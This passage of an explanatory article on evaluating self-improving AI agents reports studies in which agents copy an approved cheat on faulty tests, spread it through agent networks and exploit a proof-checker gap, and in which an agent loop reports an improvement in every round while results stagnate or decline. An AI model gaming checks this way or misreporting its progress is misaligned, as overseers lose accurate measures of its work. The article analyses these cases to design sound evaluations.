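Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the cheat was officially approved. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the work is accepted.

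The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70 per cent cheated on the next problem even though its record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent.

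Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no work was labelled "accepted". Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

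On a second problem, no agent in the networks copied the cheat in 3,055 submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the problem and the model. The experiments used at most about 20 problems, all in programming.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs found a gap in the program that checked the proofs. No one had planted a cheater in the group. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems, which would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone who saw only the number solved.

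The charity's group could do something similar without any code. Suppose a writer makes forty classrooms look sufficient by assuming an implausibly large effect, and the reviewer approves the proposal. If the proposal then goes into the group's archive, later writers will find both the trick and evidence that it gets proposals approved.

### Agents that mistake stagnation for progress

Agents can also report steady progress while nothing improves, even when they take no forbidden shortcuts. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. A simulation calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site, including the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent could not see the simulation or its results except through the feedback it received.

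Each run had six rounds, and the researchers varied who decided whether to keep a change. In one version, the agent's own report was enough. In another, a stronger model read the site's files and the changes under instructions to be critical. In the last, the system kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. These are averages over three runs of each version, all of which started at about 33 sign-ups:

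| Basis for keeping a change | Changes kept, out of 6 | Kept changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's verdict | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In all 54 rounds, the agent said its change was an improvement. Early on it was often right, because the site had obvious faults. Later it added plausible features such as testimonials, which made the page worse in the simulation, but it still reported improvements.

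The stronger model rejected many harmful changes but also 38 per cent of the helpful ones. Its main problem was that nothing in the files showed how users would respond. On a different task, with a checklist that it could verify from the files, it made no mistakes of either kind, so a cleverer judge would probably not have done much better on the original task.

The zero in the last row is true by definition, and the final sign-ups in that row could never fall below their highest point, so the useful evidence is in the other two rows. The size of the gap also depends on the formula the researchers chose for the simulated users, and there were only three runs. Their simulation had no random variation between rounds, whereas a real website would need many visitors before anyone could tell a small gain from chance.

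Outside measurements can also be misleading. One change removed the step in which users confirm their email address. Sign-ups rose, so the change counted as an improvement on the outside measure. The stronger model had rejected it, sensibly objecting that it would mostly add unverified accounts.

Park and Choi began the study after seeing an agent loop fail in a similar way on a real web service. Over six weeks, the loop approved all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The charity has a harder problem than a website because it may wait years to learn whether a study design was good. It can still get earlier outside evidence, such as its statistician's calculations and funders' decisions.

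### A sound test

Suppose the charity's group has spent a month collecting lessons and revising its workflow. To find out whether it has improved, the charity should keep a copy of the original group and have both versions write proposals on new subjects. Each part of the test rules out a different explanation for a higher score:

| Part of the test | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| New tasks that the loop never used | The group may have learned only what works for air filters |
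| Judges from outside the loop | The group may have adapted to its own reviewer's mistakes |
| The same computing budget for both versions | Extra drafts raise the chance of a good one without any improvement |
| The original group, run again at the same time | Tasks, judges and the underlying model may all have changed |
| Several rounds of improvement | A gain in the first round may stop or reverse |
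| Fresh tests of old abilities | A new lesson may interfere with an older skill |
| Blind human ratings of a sample | Model judges may share a bias that none of them can reveal |

The charity also must not use the new tasks to choose which version to test. If it tries ten revised workflows on them and reports the best result, luck will inflate that result, just as it inflated the best of ten marks.

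Judges from outside the loop can be people or models. The MASS experiment, for example, used two models from other companies. The judges should see the two versions' work in random order and without labels. They shouldn't see the reviewer's comments, since Pan and colleagues found that a shared history inflated scores.

Several rounds matter because the first result can mislead. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which early gains later reversed. It also warns that a system can lose knowledge while its behaviour stays the same. If the charity retests the group on its original air-filter proposal, the writer may reproduce a good sample-size calculation from memory without being able to do one for a different study. A new task of the same kind would show whether the writer can still do the calculation.

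If the charity claims that its group has become better at improving, it also needs the fair test of recursion from the first section, which starts the old and new improvement procedures from the same system. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes adding a control that keeps the new procedure but withholds the knowledge it has collected. This control would show whether the charity's gains came from a better way of learning lessons or only from having collected more lessons.

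The charity could collect human ratings the way Pan and colleagues did. It would mix the two groups' proposals and give each to several experts, without showing any expert both versions of the same proposal. To get a win rate instead of marks, it would show experts unlabelled pairs.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose the experts compare pairs of proposals, one from each version of the group. If the versions are equally good, the new one should win 50 per cent of the time. To detect a true win rate of p, the charity needs about

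n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a win rate of 60 per cent, this is

(0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.1² ≈ 194.

Distinguishing a win rate of 70 per cent from an even split would take only 47 comparisons, but a win rate of 55 per cent would take 783. Many gains in this field are small enough that a test with 20 or 30 comparisons would usually miss them, and it would tend to overstate the ones it detected.

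The 194 comparisons must be independent. If the charity had only 20 pairs of proposals and asked for ten verdicts on each, it would have 200 verdicts but much less information. Suppose one group happened to write an unusually good proposal on school meals. All ten judges might prefer it, which would be strong evidence about that pair but little evidence about the next subject. If verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for correlated reviewers shows that the 200 verdicts are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones. The charity would then have only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent. If the judges always agreed, the 200 verdicts would be equivalent to 20 independent ones.

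Running each group ten times on the same 20 subjects has a similar limit, as the repeated MLR-Bench runs in the MASS experiment showed. The charity should therefore spend on more subjects before paying for more verdicts or runs.

When there are few tasks, researchers can at least avoid treating repeated runs as unrelated. Vaid typically had 84 agents in each condition, six on each of 14 problems, and compared conditions within each problem. This stops an easy problem from distorting the comparison, though it can't show that the results hold for other problems. Vaid also fixed the sample sizes in advance. If the charity instead checked its results after every few pairs and stopped as soon as they looked significant, it would get a false positive far more than 5 per cent of the time.

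### Tests built for agents that learn

Ordinary benchmarks reset an agent before each task, so they can't measure whether it learns. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench to measure this. Its agents trade in markets built from real and generated price data. They have five chances to update their notes or skills, while the underlying model stays fixed.

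Before the first update and after each later one, the researchers freeze a copy of what the agent has stored and test it on held-out trading episodes. They compare the results with those of an agent that stores nothing and those of the same agent when it can't read its notes. The second comparison shows whether the notes caused a gain.

SkillOpt, one of the five methods for building up skills, scored 0.76 points higher than the agent without memory in familiar conditions, but 0.27 points lower when the researchers changed how the market looked or who else was trading. SkillBoost, another of the five, scored higher than the agent without memory in both cases, by 1.60 and 0.54 points respectively. When the underlying rules changed, no method reliably replaced its old lessons.

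The tests for forgetting show why the comparison with an untouched system matters. After three rounds of unrelated learning, SkillOpt scored lower on its original skill in 20.8 per cent of cases. The agent without memory, which had nothing to forget, scored lower in 23.6 per cent of cases, so the frequency of SkillOpt's drops alone does not show forgetting. SkillOpt's drops were larger, however, averaging 5.6 points against 3.1 for the agent without memory.

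The agents also struggled to choose among their own updates. Their internal checks agreed with the held-out results only 56 to 57 per cent of the time. A stricter rule for accepting updates halved the share of harmful ones, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but it also passed over a better version in 16.5 per cent of cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that the stricter rule helped mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by identifying better ones.

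*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark much closer to the charity's work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. Later assignments draw on details from earlier ones, such as a client's preferences or a tool the agent has already used. A grading agent checks the files the agent hands in against 16,125 criteria written by people.

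The best of the 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. These figures alone don't show how much it learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it attempted would pass about 46 per cent of all assignments and complete about 24 per cent of tasks. But later assignments may be harder, so Claude Code may have needed its experience to maintain a constant pass rate.

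The benchmark lets agents start partway through a task with the necessary files, so a better test could compare newcomers on the fourth assignment with agents that had done the first three. If the experienced agents passed more often, experience must have helped.

The researchers also let systems use feedback to revise a failed assignment once, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. But the feedback was based on the same criteria used to grade the final result, so part of this gain may have come from revealing how the work would be graded.

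The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues, judges such systems by three criteria: whether they do tasks better, keep their earlier abilities, and improve their procedure for making updates. It compares studies by whether they used independent tests, controlled the resources, checked for transfer to other tasks, and ran several rounds. EvoPathBench addresses the first two criteria well, though in a setting with exact scores. Neither benchmark tests whether the update procedure improves, so a system could do well on both without recursive improvement.

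### Should models judge open-ended work?

Model judges are cheap and can check more work than experts can. The Journal of Agent Research paid less than four cents per review, and few experts could check 16,125 criteria every time a new model came out. Even Wahi, who documents many of model judges' failures, calls them the only scalable option for assessing meaning.

Model judges can also agree closely with people. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the combined verdict of two models matched human labels on 92 per cent of the examples that people checked. The two NeurIPS committees' disagreements showed that human experts are not a perfect standard either.

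*AppliedScientist* (2026) uses agreement between models as further evidence of real improvement. Its system revised 30 human-written papers using an AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revisions. Another model, the Stanford reviewer, gave different absolute scores but showed the same upward trend. The study concludes that the papers really improved and were not merely tailored to one reviewer.

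That conclusion is too strong, because smoother prose could raise both reviewers' scores. In the experiment where models rewrote papers without new research, scores rose with three different AI reviewers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of such a shared weakness. When models rated how wordy a text was, their ratings correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more model judges would not remove a bias they all share.

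The 92 per cent agreement is also only partly reassuring, because it comes from a narrow labelling task and judging research is harder. The text-only referees in the 936-agent community could barely tell flawed drafts from corrected ones, and automated judges agreed only weakly with the 6,749 scientists in Evans's study.

A high rate of agreement on ordinary work can also fail inside a loop, because the loop keeps searching until it finds something that the judge likes. Suppose the charity's writer produces ten revisions, none of them better than the original, and the judge wrongly prefers each one with an independent probability of 8 per cent. The chance that it approves at least one is

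1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

A judge that is right 92 per cent of the time would therefore let the group record a false improvement more often than not.

Wahi proposes treating the judge as an adviser whose approval can't override a failed mechanical check. The test suite should also include a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. This is good advice for budgets, citations and code. But mechanical checks can't establish whether a study is worth doing, so the charity needs people to judge at least some of the work.

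Experts can also measure how far to trust the model. Suppose both judge the same random sample of 200 pairs, and the experts pick the new group 56 per cent of the time while the model picks it 62 per cent of the time. If the model also picks the new group in 62 per cent of another 1,000 pairs, a simple correction subtracts the six-point difference and estimates the true win rate at 56 per cent.

The benefit of the extra 1,000 model verdicts depends on how often they match the experts' verdicts on individual pairs. If they match on 92 per cent of pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 400 expert verdicts. If they match on only 80 per cent, it is hardly more precise than one based on the experts' 200 verdicts alone. So the charity should measure agreement on its own group's latest proposals before paying for thousands of model verdicts, and again whenever the group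 changes.
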